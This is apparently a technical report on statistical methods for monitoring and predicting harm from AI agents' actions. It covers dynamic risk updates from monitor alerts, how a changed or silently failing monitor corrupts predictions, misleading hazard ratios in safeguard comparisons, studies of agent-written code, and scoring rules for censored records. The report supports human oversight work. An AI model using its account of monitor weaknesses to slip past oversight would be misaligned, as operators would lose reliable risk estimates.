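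Landmarking also takes much less computing time than joint modelling. *Software Application Profile*, which presents a landmarking program, reports that fitting a model took less than a tenth of a second, compared with more than 240 seconds for a joint model in one widely available package. Four minutes is manageable for a single model, but joint models take longer to fit as the number of signals grows. *A comparative study of methods for dynamic survival analysis* notes that joint models with several signals are difficult to compute because each signal adds its own random effects.

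According to Rizopoulos and colleagues, landmarking assumes that neither the timing of readings nor the end of observation depends on earlier readings. A joint model allows both to depend on them, provided the model is roughly correct. The difference matters when an operator checks more often after a bad reading.

For AI actions, landmarking seems the better starting point. Operators can collect dozens of signals, and a smooth curve would describe error rates poorly because they often jump when a new version is deployed or load becomes heavy. A joint model is more attractive when there are few recorded harms and one signal that changes gradually.

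### What breaks the update

Some signals react to harm that has already happened. If the records give the date of discovery instead of the date of harm, these signals seem to predict harm very well. Suppose that 50 of the 197 early harms in the example are still undiscovered on day 30, that each has set off an alert, and that all harms are discovered by day 90. The day-30 log then contains 707 actions with an alert and no known harm, 165 of which are later found to be harmful. A model fitted to this log would give a risk of 23% after an alert, but 50 of the 165 harms had already happened by day 30 and could no longer be prevented. The analyst has to discard any reading taken after the date of harm.

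Changing the monitor also invalidates the prediction, even if the agent stays the same. If a new version of the monitor raises alerts for 10% of sound actions instead of 5%, the risk after an alert falls from 17.5% to 10.2%, but the old model still gives 17.5%. A monitor that stops working without anyone noticing is more dangerous, because every action then appears to have no alert and the model gives each a risk of 0.8% when the average is 2.0%. The recorded features should therefore include the monitor's version, and the model should not treat a missing reading as a normal one.

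Alerts that trigger intervention distort the records, as described for reverted actions. If reviewers revert most actions with alerts, a model refitted on the resulting records may associate alerts with lower risk. This problem particularly affects landmarking. If a reviewer reverts an action on day 45 because of a reading on day 44, a model that uses only readings up to day 30 cannot account for that reading. A joint model can, if the reviewer relied only on recorded readings. Tsiatis and Davidian show that the joint model's usual likelihood requires that, given the recorded history, the end of observation does not depend on the hidden random effects. A reviewer who also reads the code and spots the flaw would violate that condition.

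### Uses on AI systems

No published study appears to use a joint model or landmarking to update the risk of harm from an AI system's actions. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* estimates a hazard at each step of a run, but it does so from the model and the experimental conditions, which are fixed at the start, so nothing the agent does during the run changes the predicted risk.

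The closest example is the monitor that Li and colleagues built to warn that a language model was about to abandon a correct answer. At each turn t without a failure, it calculates the risk over the next two turns as 1 − S(t + 2)/S(t). When the monitor warned correctly, its first alert came a median of two turns before the failure.

This has the form of a dynamic prediction, but it may not respond to new evidence. If the model's summaries of drift cover the whole conversation, S is a single fixed curve, and the risk changes only because time passes. A true dynamic prediction would recalculate the summaries from the turns so far. Li and colleagues also ran the test on finished conversations, so it does not show whether anyone could have used the warnings to prevent a failure.

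The monitor would also be much less useful for rare harm. It raised alerts in 76% of the test conversations that failed and 19% of the rest. Because 63% of all the test conversations failed, about 87% of those with an alert went on to fail. If only 1% of actions caused harm and the monitor raised alerts at the same rates, about 4% of its alerts would be correct.

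## Why hazard ratios mislead when systems or safeguards are compared

Operators also have to compare groups of actions, such as those of two agents, or those an agent took with and without a safeguard. Studies often summarise such a comparison in a single hazard ratio. Suppose that 10 in 10,000 of the unsafeguarded actions that have caused no harm before a given day cause harm on that day. A hazard ratio of 0.8 means that 8 in 10,000 of the comparable safeguarded actions do.

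The ratio h₁(t)/h₀(t), where 1 stands for the group with the safeguard and 0 for the group without it, can be different every day. A Cox regression with the group as its only feature combines the daily ratios into one average. This average describes every day correctly only if the hazards are proportional. The cumulative hazards then have the same constant ratio θ, and since S = exp(−H),

S₁(t) = S₀(t)^θ.

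If the hazard ratio θ is 0.5 and 10% of actions without the safeguard cause harm within 30 days, then 5.1% of actions with the safeguard cause harm in that time (1 − 0.9^0.5 ≈ 0.051).

The hazards are proportional if all actions carry the same risk and the safeguard multiplies every hazard by the same factor. When actions differ in risk, the group's hazard ratio can change over time even if the safeguard's effect on each action stays constant.

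### Selection among survivors

Suppose 10% of an agent's actions have a hazard of 0.1 per day and the other 90% have a hazard of 0.001. A safeguard halves every hazard at all times. The operator applies it to 10,000 actions chosen at random and leaves another 10,000 without it, so each group starts with 1,000 dangerous actions.

On day 0, the average hazard is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0109 without the safeguard and half that with it, so the hazard ratio is 0.50. By day 30, the groups have changed.

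| On day 30 | Without safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions still without harm | 1,000 × exp(−3) = 50 | 1,000 × exp(−1.5) = 223 |
| Other actions still without harm | 9,000 × exp(−0.03) = 8,734 | 9,000 × exp(−0.015) = 8,866 |
| Harms per day | 50 × 0.1 + 8,734 × 0.001 = 13.7 | 223 × 0.05 + 8,866 × 0.0005 = 15.6 |
| Hazard | 13.7 / 8,784 = 0.00156 | 15.6 / 9,089 = 0.00172 |

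By this point, 9.1% of the actions with the safeguard have caused harm, compared with 12.2% of those without it. But the hazard ratio is now 0.00172/0.00156, or 1.10, which makes the safeguard look harmful.

The ratio rises above 1 because the safeguard has kept more of the dangerous actions from causing harm so far. Dangerous actions make up 2.5% of the remaining actions with the safeguard and 0.6% of those without it. Random allocation made the groups alike on day 0, but the hazard ratio on day 30 compares only the actions that have caused no harm by then, and these differ between the groups. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán drew attention to this problem in his 2010 article "The Hazards of Hazard Ratios". The problem is another effect of frailty, and unlike immortal-time bias, it arises even when the analyst has defined the groups correctly.

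| Day | Hazard ratio that day | Cox estimate if follow-up ends that day | Harm so far, without safeguard | Harm so far, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| 30 | 1.10 | 0.73 | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| 60 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 15.2% | 12.2% |
| 365 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 37.5% | 25.0% |

The daily ratio stays above 1 from about day 21 to day 42. An operator who mistook this for the safeguard's effect on older actions might switch it off after three weeks, which would double the hazard of every remaining action. The ratio returns to 0.50 once both groups have almost no dangerous actions left.

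### Follow-up, crossing curves and omitted features

The Cox estimates in the table are all for the same safeguard. A study that followed the actions for 10 days would give a hazard ratio of 0.60, and one that followed them for 60 days would give 0.78. A reader could easily conclude that the safeguard worked less well in the longer study. Censoring can shift the estimate in the same way, because it changes how much weight each day gets.

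A single hazard ratio is least informative when the survival curves cross. Suppose agent A's actions have a hazard of 0.002 per day for the first 30 days and 0.0005 per day afterwards, and agent B's have the same two hazards in reverse order. By day 30, 5.8% of A's actions and 1.5% of B's have caused harm. By day 60, both figures are 7.2%, and by day 90 they are 8.6% and 12.6%. With 60 days of follow-up, a Cox regression gives a hazard ratio close to 1, although the daily hazards differ by a factor of four throughout.

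Hazard ratios are also non-collapsible, which means that the ratio for a whole group need not be an average of the ratios within its parts. In the safeguard example, the ratio is 0.50 both among dangerous actions and among the others, but a 30-day study of all actions together gives 0.73 unless the regression adjusts for the kind of action, in which case it gives 0.50. Confounding cannot explain the gap, because the operator allocated the safeguard at random. Two studies that adjust for different features can therefore report different ratios even if both were done correctly.

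### The case for reporting them anyway

Defenders of hazard ratios reply that a group's ratio still describes a real difference between two survival curves, and that random allocation means the safeguard caused that difference. The formula S₁ = S₀^θ also converts the ratio into probabilities. With the 30-day estimate of 0.73 and a 12.2% risk without the safeguard, it gives a 9.0% risk with the safeguard, close to the true 9.1%. A ratio also uses the timing of every harm, and it may carry over better than a percentage-point difference to settings with a different overall risk.

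These points hold as long as nobody applies the ratio outside the period used to estimate it. Using a ratio of 0.73 to predict harm within a year gives 29%, but the true figure is 25%.

The problem disappears when harm is rare, but only if it is rare among the dangerous actions too. Few actions then leave the comparison in either group, and the hazard ratio is close to the ratio of the two probabilities of harm. Suppose instead that only 0.1% of actions have the hazard of 0.1 and the rest have a hazard of 0.00001. Without the safeguard, only about one action in 800 causes harm within 30 days, but the hazard ratio on day 30 is still 1.08, because the few dangerous actions account for most of the harm and leave the comparison at different rates in the two groups.

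### Comparing probabilities and harm-free time

The simplest alternative is the difference in the probability of harm at a chosen horizon,

F₁(τ) − F₀(τ),

which the analyst can estimate with a Kaplan–Meier curve for each group. In the safeguard example, it is −3.1 percentage points at 30 days, or about 31 fewer harms per 1,000 actions. It does not have the problem of non-collapsibility. The safeguard lowers the 30-day risk by 17.3 points among dangerous actions and by 1.5 points among the others, and weighting these by 10% and 90% gives the overall 3.1 points.

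This difference depends on the horizon τ, and it counts harm that the safeguard only postpones beyond τ as prevented. Among the dangerous actions, 95% cause harm within 30 days without the safeguard and 78% with it. By day 100, over 99% have done so even with the safeguard. Analysts should therefore report the difference at several horizons and choose them before seeing the curves, since they could otherwise pick those where the gap is widest.

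The other common measure is the restricted mean time without harm,

R(τ) = ∫₀^τ S(t) dt,

which is the average number of days within the first τ that an action goes without causing harm. It equals the area under the survival curve up to τ. For the ten actions from the start of the report, S is 1 for 10 days, 0.9 for 30 days and 0.75 for 20 days, so R(60) is 10 + 27 + 15 = 52 days.

In the safeguard example, R(30) is 27.5 days without the safeguard and 28.4 days with it. Over a year, the safeguard adds 26 days. The measure also distinguishes the two agents whose curves cross. Both agents have the same probability of harm by day 60, but B's actions go 1.3 days longer without harm on average because B's harm comes later.

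Restricted mean time can make important differences look trivial when harm is rare. If 1% of actions cause harm within 90 days, a perfect safeguard can add at most 0.9 days to the mean. Differences that appear late in the period also have little effect on the mean, because an action that causes harm on day 85 loses only 5 of its 90 harm-free days.

Neither measure requires proportional hazards, but each requires independent censoring and records from both groups up to τ. They also don't correct for differences in the kinds of action each group contains. If one agent mostly edits documentation and the other mostly changes databases, the analyst can fit a model of F(τ | x), predict the risk of every action as if the first agent had taken it and then as if the second had, and average each set of predictions separately. A Cox regression can supply these predictions, so analysts can keep the hazard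 model and report probabilities instead of the hazard ratio.

### How long agent-written code stays unmodified

Several studies have compared how long code written by AI agents and by humans stays unmodified after developers merge it. A hazard ratio below 1 in these studies does not mean that agents' code is safer, because a modification is not a harm and an unnoticed flaw can stay unmodified. But the studies show how much the choice of method can affect a comparison between systems.

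In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues followed 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 merged pull requests (proposed sets of changes) in 215 repositories. They used a Cox regression to compare agents' lines only with human lines in the same repository. When they weighted every pull request equally, the hazard ratio for modification was 0.83 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.93), so agents' code was modified later than human code. Weighting every line equally instead gave a ratio of 0.91 (0.69 to 1.20), which is not a significant difference between agents' and human code.

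The two weightings measure different things. In an example from the study, one pull request adds 10,000 lines and 99 others add 10 lines each. If developers reformat the large one a week later and leave the rest alone, they have modified 91% of the lines but code from only 1% of the pull requests. For harm, the equivalent choice is whether to count every command an agent runs or every task.

The hazards were not proportional in this study. The hazard ratio was 1.01 in the first 14 days, 0.85 from day 14 to day 90 and 0.65 after that. The last figure compares only lines that nobody had modified by day 90. These lines may differ between the groups in ways that the regression did not measure, so the falling ratio may not mean that agents' code ages better.

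The alternative measures provide weaker evidence of a difference. Over the first 90 days, agents' lines stayed unmodified for an average of 0.8 days longer than human lines (−2.3 to 3.8), and over the first 150 days, for 2.2 days longer (−3.4 to 7.9). Neither difference is significant, partly because most of the gap appeared late. By the end of 2025, developers had modified 28.0% of agents' lines and 34.5% of human lines, a gap of 6.5 percentage points. But this gap is not measured at a fixed horizon, because developers had less time to modify the agents' lines. Projects merged the median pull request from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code about ten weeks later than the median human one.

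The merge date also makes the hazard ratio harder to interpret, because the late follow-up of these four assistants falls in a different part of the year. Their ratio was 0.76 in the main analysis, but 0.96 (0.74 to 1.24) when Rahman and colleagues compared only code merged in the same repository and month. Few repositories had both kinds of code in the same month, so this estimate is imprecise and a real difference remains possible.

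### Many lines, few repositories

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) repeated the comparison on the same code under 88 combinations of analysis choices. The choices included how to follow a line through later changes, which files to keep, what counts as a modification, and whether to compare code across all repositories or only within each one. They analysed Devin, which works on whole tasks autonomously, separately from the four assistants that developers supervise more closely.

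The result for Devin depended mainly on how the researchers calculated the standard errors. The table shows the 22 analyses that compared Devin's code with human code across repositories.

| Standard errors | Devin's code modified later | No significant difference | Devin's code modified sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every line as independent | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Clustered by pull request | 0 | 13 | 9 |
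| Clustered by repository | 1 | 18 | 3 |

Lines in the same repository are not independent, because one commit can modify thousands of them. Clustered standard errors account for this by adding up the lines' contributions to the estimate within each repository and measuring how much the totals vary between repositories. In the analysis of all lines, the standard error of the logarithm of Devin's hazard ratio was 0.008 when lines were treated as independent and 0.38 with clustering. Clustering therefore makes the variance more than 2,000 times as large, so the 466,390 lines in that comparison contain about as much information as 200 independent ones. The 95% interval for the ratio widens from 0.88–0.91 to 0.43–1.89.

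The three remaining results in which Devin's code was modified sooner could easily be due to chance. When Rahman and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels that marked pull requests as Devin's or a human's, at least three such results appeared in 35% of the shuffles.

None of the 22 within-repository analyses found a significant difference for Devin. This is weak evidence that the two kinds of code are alike, because only 31 repositories contained both. The comparison could reliably detect only a hazard ratio below 0.32 or above 3.13.

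Clustering does not stop a large pull request from dominating the estimate. One pull request contributed 36,537 lines, or 42% of all Devin's code, and developers modified only 4.8% of those lines. Devin's hazard ratio across repositories was 0.90 with this pull request and 1.42 without it, though neither differs significantly from 1.

The results for the four supervised assistants were more stable. Of the 44 hazard ratio estimates, 42 were below 1. In 24 analyses, the assistants' code was modified significantly later when errors were clustered by repository. This was more than chance would explain, but the effect came mostly from GitHub Copilot. The interval of 0.75 to 0.93 in the first study accounted only for dependence within pull requests, so it may be too narrow. But for the supervised assistants, the difference within repositories was still significant when errors were clustered by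 repository and each pull request counted equally.

The curves also crossed. Thirty days after merging, 90.4% of human lines were still unmodified, compared with 88.8% for the supervised assistants and 88.2% for Devin, but at about 45 to 60 days the agents' curves rose above the human one and mostly stayed there. These differences are not significant with clustered standard errors, but a three-week study and a six-month study of the same code could rank humans and agents in opposite orders.

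Harm records are likely to have the same dependence. If one outage turns 500 of an agent's settings into 500 recorded harms, an analysis that treats them as independent will greatly overstate how much the operator has learned about the agent. The analyst should cluster by system, not just by outage, because the settings that caused no harm also shared systems. Reliable standard errors also require records from many systems.

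### Modifications that fix bugs

Corrective modifications to code, which include bug fixes, security fixes and reverts, are a closer measure of harm than modifications of any kind. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026, comparing lines within repositories and clustering standard errors by repository. The hazard ratio of agents' lines to human lines was 1.11 (0.85 to 1.45) for modifications of any kind and 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12) for corrective modifications.

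75.8% of agents' lines survived to the end of the study, compared with 65.6% of human lines. These raw shares seem to contradict the first hazard ratio because, unlike the ratio, they don't account for the age of the lines or for differences between repositories. Agents' lines were younger on average, so there had been less time to modify them, and repositories change their code at very different rates.

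For bug fixes alone, the probabilities are easier to interpret than the hazard ratio. Within 180 days, bug-fixing commits had modified 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines, a difference of 13 lines in 1,000. The ratio of these probabilities, 1.48, is close to the hazard ratio of 1.51, as expected for a rare event. Xia and Miller also found no clear change in the hazard ratio for bug fixes after 21 days, which makes a single average easier to defend than in *Will It Survive?*.

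Even a bug-fixing commit can modify lines that had nothing to do with the bug, and the result depends on how the analyst identifies such commits. When Rahman and colleagues applied a similar design to their own data, the ratio for corrective modifications was 0.68 if they labelled commits mainly by keywords and 1.37 if they used language models. The direction of the estimate thus changed with the definition of the event, though neither figure was significantly different from 1, so they don't refute Xia and Miller's result.

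An average hazard ratio can also hide differences between projects. Xia and Miller estimated a separate ratio for each of 177 projects and found that agents' code fared worse relative to human code in projects where developers merged a larger share of pull requests without review. Each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges was associated with a ratio about 6% higher. This association can't show that reviewing more code would lower the ratio, and the six project characteristics they examined explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

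### Reverts within 90 days

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) avoided hazard ratios by comparing reverts at a fixed 90-day horizon. All 26,283 merged pull requests in the analysis had a full 90 days of follow-up, so the share reverted in that time directly estimates F(90), where the event is a revert rather than harm.

| Author | Reverted within 90 days | Difference from humans, in percentage points |
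|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | −5.4 |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | −1.0 |
| Cursor | 11.4% | −0.1 |
| Humans | 11.5% | – |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | +1.0 |
| Devin | 14.5% | +3.0 |

Only the differences for Codex and Devin were statistically significant. These figures are easy to understand, and selection among survivors does not affect them because every pull request stays in the denominator for the full 90 days.

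However, a fixed horizon does not make the groups comparable. The human pull requests came from 810 repositories, while about 70% of the agents' pull requests in the full dataset came from other repositories, so the comparison partly reflects differences between projects. The significance tests also treated every pull request as independent. Kraishan identified reverts from the messages of later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most. This method misses changes that developers undid without saying so in the commit message, and it may count a revert of someone else's change to the same file.

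## Scoring predictions while outcomes are still arriving

An operator who relies on an evaluator needs to know how good its probabilities are, usually before every outcome is in. The concordance index doesn't measure this, because it depends only on the order of the predictions. A scoring rule assigns a number to each predicted probability by comparing it with what happened. For yes-or-no outcomes the most common rule is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with harm as 1 and no harm as 0. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if no harm follows and 0.81 if harm does, and a lower average score is better.

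### What open cases do to an ordinary score

Suppose 10,000 actions all have the same constant hazard and a 10% probability of causing harm within 30 days. When the operator closes the log, half the actions are more than 30 days old and half are 15 days old. In each half, 257 actions caused harm by day 15. In the older half, another 243 caused harm by day 30 and 4,500 did not. In the younger half, the 30-day outcomes of the other 4,743 are still unknown.

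If every action gets the same forecast, the average Brier score is lowest when that forecast equals the share of harmful actions in the data. An operator who counts open cases as harmless has 757 harms among 10,000 actions, so the best-scoring forecast is 7.6%. An operator who drops the open cases has 757 harms among 5,257 actions, and the best-scoring forecast is 14.4%. In both cases, an evaluator that forecasts the true rate of 10% scores worse than one that forecasts the operator's incorrect rate.

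Weighting each action by 1/G, as for reverted actions, corrects this. G is the probability that an action is still under observation, which is 1 before day 15 and one half afterwards. So the 514 early harms count once, and the 243 later harms and 4,500 harmless actions count twice. That gives 1,000 harms among 10,000 actions, or 10%.

| Forecast for every action | Open cases counted as harmless | Open cases dropped | Weighted by 1/G |
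|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6% | **0.0700** | 0.1279 | 0.0906 |
| 10% | 0.0706 | 0.1252 | **0.0900** |
| 14.4% | 0.0746 | **0.1233** | 0.0919 |

In the last column, the true forecast beats the 7.6% forecast by only 0.0006 per action. That lead would reach two standard errors after about 2,500 actions with complete outcomes, or about 3,800 with half the actions cut off at day 15.

### Proper scores for censored records

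A score is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. The distinction matters because a useless score can be proper. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a score that is always 42, whatever the forecast and outcome.

With censoring, the score can use only the observed record (Y, Δ), so its expected value averages over both the time to harm and the time when observation ends. The true F must still have the best expected score. If forecasts vary with an action's features, this should hold for each kind of action separately, because errors on different kinds could otherwise cancel out.

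For a forecast F(τ), the weighted Brier score of one action is

- (1 − F(τ))² / G(Y) if it caused harm by τ;
- F(τ)² / G(τ) if it was still under observation and without harm after τ;
- zero if its observation ended by τ without harm.

Here G(Y) is the probability of being under observation just before the harm. In the example, a forecast of 10% scores 0.81 if the harm occurs on day 10, 1.62 if it occurs on day 20, and 0.02 if the action passes day 30 without harm. An open action scores zero, but it still helps to determine G.

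The integrated Brier score averages the Brier score of an evaluator's predictions over all horizons from 0 to a chosen maximum, so it also measures how accurately they predict the timing of harm. Suppose one evaluator predicts the true curve, in which 10% of the actions cause harm within 30 days, and a second predicts the same 10% but expects all of the harm immediately. At day 30 both have an expected score of 0.090. Averaged over the 30 days, the first scores 0.047 and the second 0.051.

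Low Brier scores are easy to get when harm is rare. If 1% of actions cause harm, a forecast of 0% for every action scores 0.0100 and a forecast of 1% scores 0.0099. An evaluator's score therefore means little until the operator compares it with the score from forecasting the same Kaplan–Meier probability for every action.

### The censored log score

The censored log score is the likelihood from model training with its sign reversed, so that lower is better:

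−Δ·log f(Y) − (1 − Δ)·log S(Y),

where f = h·S is the density of the time to harm. For the true curve in the example, a harm on day 10 scores 5.69 and an action still open on day 15 scores 0.05.

Suppose the analyst ends every record by day 30 and uses the log score, where lower is better, to compare three forecasts with constant hazards. The true forecast, which implies a 10% chance of harm by day 30, has an average score of 0.503. Forecasts that imply 7.6% and 14.4% score 0.506 and 0.510. The true forecast gets the best score without any estimate of G, which is the log score's main practical advantage.

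The logarithmic score needs a probability density, which an evaluator that gives only a probability at day 30 does not supply. The score is infinitely bad if harm occurs at a moment to which the evaluator gave zero density, and a curve that moves in steps has zero density at every moment between its steps. The score also depends on the unit of time, since measuring in hours instead of days adds log 24, or 3.18, for every harm.

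Many models return the survival function S only on a grid of time points, so the analyst has to approximate the density from the differences between successive values of S. Zobolas and colleagues tested the effect of the grid by keeping only 16 of 758 time points. The log score of the same random survival forest improved from 3.07 to 2.50, while that of the true curve worsened from 1.50 to 1.58. The ranking of the models hardly changed, but because the scores did, log scores are comparable only between evaluators scored on the same records and the same grid.

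### Common scores that reward the wrong forecast

*Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (Rindt, Hu and colleagues, 2022) proves that the censored log score is strictly proper if censoring is independent given the features. It also shows that two popular alternatives can fail to be proper.

The weighted Brier score fails when censoring depends on features but the analyst uses one pooled G for all actions. Suppose an agent's old version took 5,000 actions, all followed past day 30. Its new version took another 5,000, of which 1,000 were followed past day 30 and 4,000 for 15 days. Both versions have the same constant hazard and a 10% risk of harm by day 30. The pooled G after day 15 is 0.6.

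| Version | Harms by day 15 | Later harms, weighted | No harm by day 30, weighted | Best-scoring forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 257 | 243 / 0.6 = 405 | 4,500 / 0.6 = 7,500 | 8.1% |
| New | 257 | 49 / 0.6 = 82 | 900 / 0.6 = 1,500 | 18.4% |

An evaluator gets a better score by calling the new version more than twice as dangerous as the old one, though they are equally safe. Estimating G separately for each version, as 1 and 0.2 after day 15, brings both back to 10%.

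Zobolas and colleagues assume only that T and C are independent across all actions taken together, and they state that their results also cover forecasts that depend on features. This example meets that assumption, because both versions have the same distribution of T, but the pooled score still rewards the wrong forecast. Pooling G therefore also requires the condition Rindt and colleagues identified, that censoring does not depend on the features.

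The other failure concerns the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. When the time to harm T is known, a plot of the outcome is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at T. The CRPS adds up the squared gap between this step and the forecast curve:

∫₀ᵀ F(s)² ds + ∫_T^∞ (1 − F(s))² ds.

In 2020, Avati and others adapted it to censored records by keeping the first integral up to Y and including the second only if harm occurred. After an observed harm, this version penalises the forecast at all later times for any probability not yet assigned to harm, but after an open action's observation ends, it never penalises the forecast for predicting harm too soon. The score therefore favours forecasts that predict harm too early.

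Zobolas and colleagues give a counterexample in which T and C both have a constant hazard of 1. The true forecast has an expected score of 0.208, but a forecast with a hazard of 1.5 does better, at 0.195.

### Censoring the forecast before scoring it

If an action's observation ends at time c, harm at c + 1 and harm at c + 1,000 leave the same record. Jonkers and colleagues therefore censor the forecast at c too, by combining all the probability it gives to later harm into a single outcome, "no harm by c". Any proper score can then compare the censored forecast with the censored record, because both describe the same set of possible outcomes.

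For the Brier score at τ, an action gets its ordinary score if c is later than τ. Otherwise it gets zero whatever the forecast was, even if it has already caused harm. For the 10,000 actions, this means scoring only the older half, which has 500 harms among 5,000 actions, or 10%.

This rule selects actions by age alone, whereas dropping the open cases keeps the 257 harms from the younger half and discards the 4,743 actions in that half that had not caused any. The rule requires the censoring time of every action, including those that caused harm. An operator who stops all observation on one closing date can calculate these times from the dates of the actions. Ignoring the 257 early harms loses some precision, so the true forecast needs about 5,000 actions, rather than 3,800, to outscore a forecast of 7.6% by two standard errors.

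In other records, the censoring time of a harmful action is unknown. If a setting crashed a server on day 10, nobody may know whether its log would otherwise have lasted until day 15 or day 60. Jonkers and colleagues then average the score over the censoring times that remain possible. Given that the action was under observation at Y, the probability that it would still have been so at τ is G(τ)/G(Y), so a harm by τ scores

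(1 − F(τ))² · G(τ)/G(Y),

and an action still without harm after τ scores F(τ)². Dividing both by G(τ) gives the weighted Brier score. The division doesn't involve the forecast, so it can't change which forecast scores best for a given kind of action.

The same averaging repairs the CRPS. The first integral again runs up to Y, and an observed harm adds

∫_Y^∞ (G(s)/G(Y)) · (1 − F(s))² ds.

The score penalises the forecast less at later times s, when the action is less likely to have still been under observation, so long horizons that few actions have reached contribute little to the total. In the counterexample, the true forecast now scores 0.167 and the one with the higher hazard scores 0.179. This censored CRPS is an integrated Brier score that weights each horizon by G.

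Applying the method to the log score gives the usual censored log score, because G drops out. Jonkers and colleagues prove that all these scores are proper if censoring is independent of the event time given the features and G is correct.

### Letting the forecast fill in the missing outcomes

Another approach splits each open action between the outcomes it might still have. Yanagisawa (2023), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, extends four standard scores in this way, including the log score and the Brier score. Suppose an action's observation ends at c, between two points on the forecast's time grid, and the later point is z. The extended log score treats the action partly as a harm by z, with weight

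w = (F(z) − F(c)) / (1 − F(c)),

and partly as a harm after z, with weight 1 − w. Yanagisawa proves that the extended scores are proper under certain conditions, one of which is that such weights come from the true distribution. Nobody knows that distribution, and a common shortcut is to calculate w from the forecast being scored.

The shortcut lets a forecaster influence how its own open cases count. Suppose a Brier score at day 30 uses the shortcut to split the 4,743 open actions. The true forecast implies that 5.1% of them will cause harm between day 15 and day 30, and its average score is 0.090. A forecast of 7.6% harm, all of it before day 15, implies that none of them will. The score then counts them all as harmless and improves to 0.070. A forecaster can therefore get a better score by choosing a forecast that reintroduces the first error in this section.

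Jonkers and colleagues found such reversals in simulations with four patterns of censoring. When the weights came from the forecast, the log, Brier and ranked probability scores each ranked the true forecast below a wrong one in at least one pattern, and sometimes last of five. The true forecast always ranked first when the weights came from the true distribution, and also under the scores that use only G. The ranking under those scores was largely stable when G was estimated.

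### No score reaches past the longest follow-up

None of these scores depends on the part of a forecast that extends past the longest time any action has been observed. Suppose two evaluators give identical curves up to day 60, but then one predicts no further harm and the other predicts that 90% of actions will cause harm within a year. If the oldest action in the log is 60 days old, both evaluators will get the same score, however many actions the log contains.

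Jonkers and colleagues prove that any score based on censored records can be strictly proper only at times when G is above zero, so two years of follow-up isn't enough to check a five-year risk. In particular, no score can check an evaluator's never-harm fraction unless something outside the records limits how late harm can occur.

The limit applies to each kind of action separately. If an agent's new version is 15 days old, G at day 30 is zero for its actions. A 30-day score for the whole log therefore does not measure how accurate the predictions are for that version. The operator has to shorten the horizon to less than 15 days or state that the score covers only the old version.

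Weighted scores are also unreliable just before the limit, because the few actions followed that long get very large weights, as in the earlier estimates of risk without reversals.

### Does the Brier score exaggerate harm when most actions are harmless?

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Zobolas and colleagues argue that the weighted Brier score favours predictions that understate survival, and so overstate the probability of harm, when some cases never have the event and follow-up is finite. They say this happens even if G is known exactly. If they are right, this matters a great deal for AI actions. Jonkers and colleagues, however, find the same score proper wherever G is above zero.

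The claimed bias comes from a formula for the expected score. Let p be the forecast probability of harm by τ, and let ε be the probability that neither harm nor the end of observation ever comes. In the notation used here, the formula is

(1 − p)²·F(τ) + p²·(S(τ) − ε/G(τ)).

Without the ε term, this expression is minimized at the correct value, p = F(τ). The ε term raises the minimizing p to F(τ)/(1 − ε/G(τ)).

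Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 actions cause harm within 30 days, the other 9,000 never do, and the operator follows all of them for 60 days. If the 9,000 count as never reaching either harm or the end of observation, ε is 0.9, and the formula gives 0.1/(1 − 0.9), or 100%, as the best-scoring forecast for day 30. But for a forecast of p, the total score calculated from the records is 1,000(1 − p)² + 9,000p², which is lowest at 10%.

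The discrepancy arises because the derivation averages the score only over finite times at which harm or censoring can occur. This omits actions that have neither at any finite time, although the score includes them. Each such action has Y greater than τ, so it contributes p²/G(τ). These actions make up a share ε of the total, so the formula is missing exactly εp²/G(τ). With this term added, the expected score is (1 − p)²·F(τ) + p²·S(τ), and the bias disappears at every τ where G is above zero.

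A real log contains no such actions. The closing date ends observation for every action, so each harmless action is recorded as censored on its last day of observation, with Y = 60 and Δ = 0 in this case. As long as the analyst keeps the harmless actions in the sum, the score is proper, and Jonkers and colleagues are right.

The same omission affects a second claim, that the censored log score also becomes improper. In the counterexample, ε = 0.04 and a wrong forecast scores better than the true one by 0.0117. The wrong forecast puts the probability of never having the event at 0.1, when the true probability is 0.2. Restoring the missing 4% of cases therefore worsens its score relative to the true forecast's by 0.04 × log(0.2/0.1), or 0.0277, which leaves it 0.016 worse than the true forecast.

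Zobolas and colleagues also ran simulations in which follow-up ended at the time by which 80% of the events would have occurred. Even with 10,000 cases in each test set, wrong forecasts got better Brier scores than correct ones at a late horizon in 6.35% of the simulations. A likely explanation is the choice of horizon, which in their main design was the 90th percentile of the observed times. If more than a tenth of the records end on the closing day, that percentile is the closing day. No record then has Y greater than τ, so every open case scores zero and only the events contribute to the score. Repeating the simulation with a slightly earlier horizon would test this explanation.

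Analysts can easily make the same mistake with harm records. In the 60-day example, a Brier score at day 60 that requires Y > 60 leaves out all 9,000 harmless actions, so it favours a forecast of 100%. This mistake may also explain the perfect Brier score at round 8 in the study of language models that abandon correct answers. The operator should choose a horizon before the last day of follow-up, or count actions that completed the last day as having reached it, in both the score and G.

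### What remains of the advice against a single horizon

Zobolas and colleagues advise against using the weighted Brier score at a single horizon, especially a late one. Chance variation in the score is a good reason for this advice, but the supposed bias is not. In one experiment, they compared nine models on 100 simulated test sets of 1,000 cases each. At a single horizon, the Brier scores of better and worse models overlapped heavily, particularly when 64% of cases were censored. The integrated score separated the models better, and the log score separated them most clearly.

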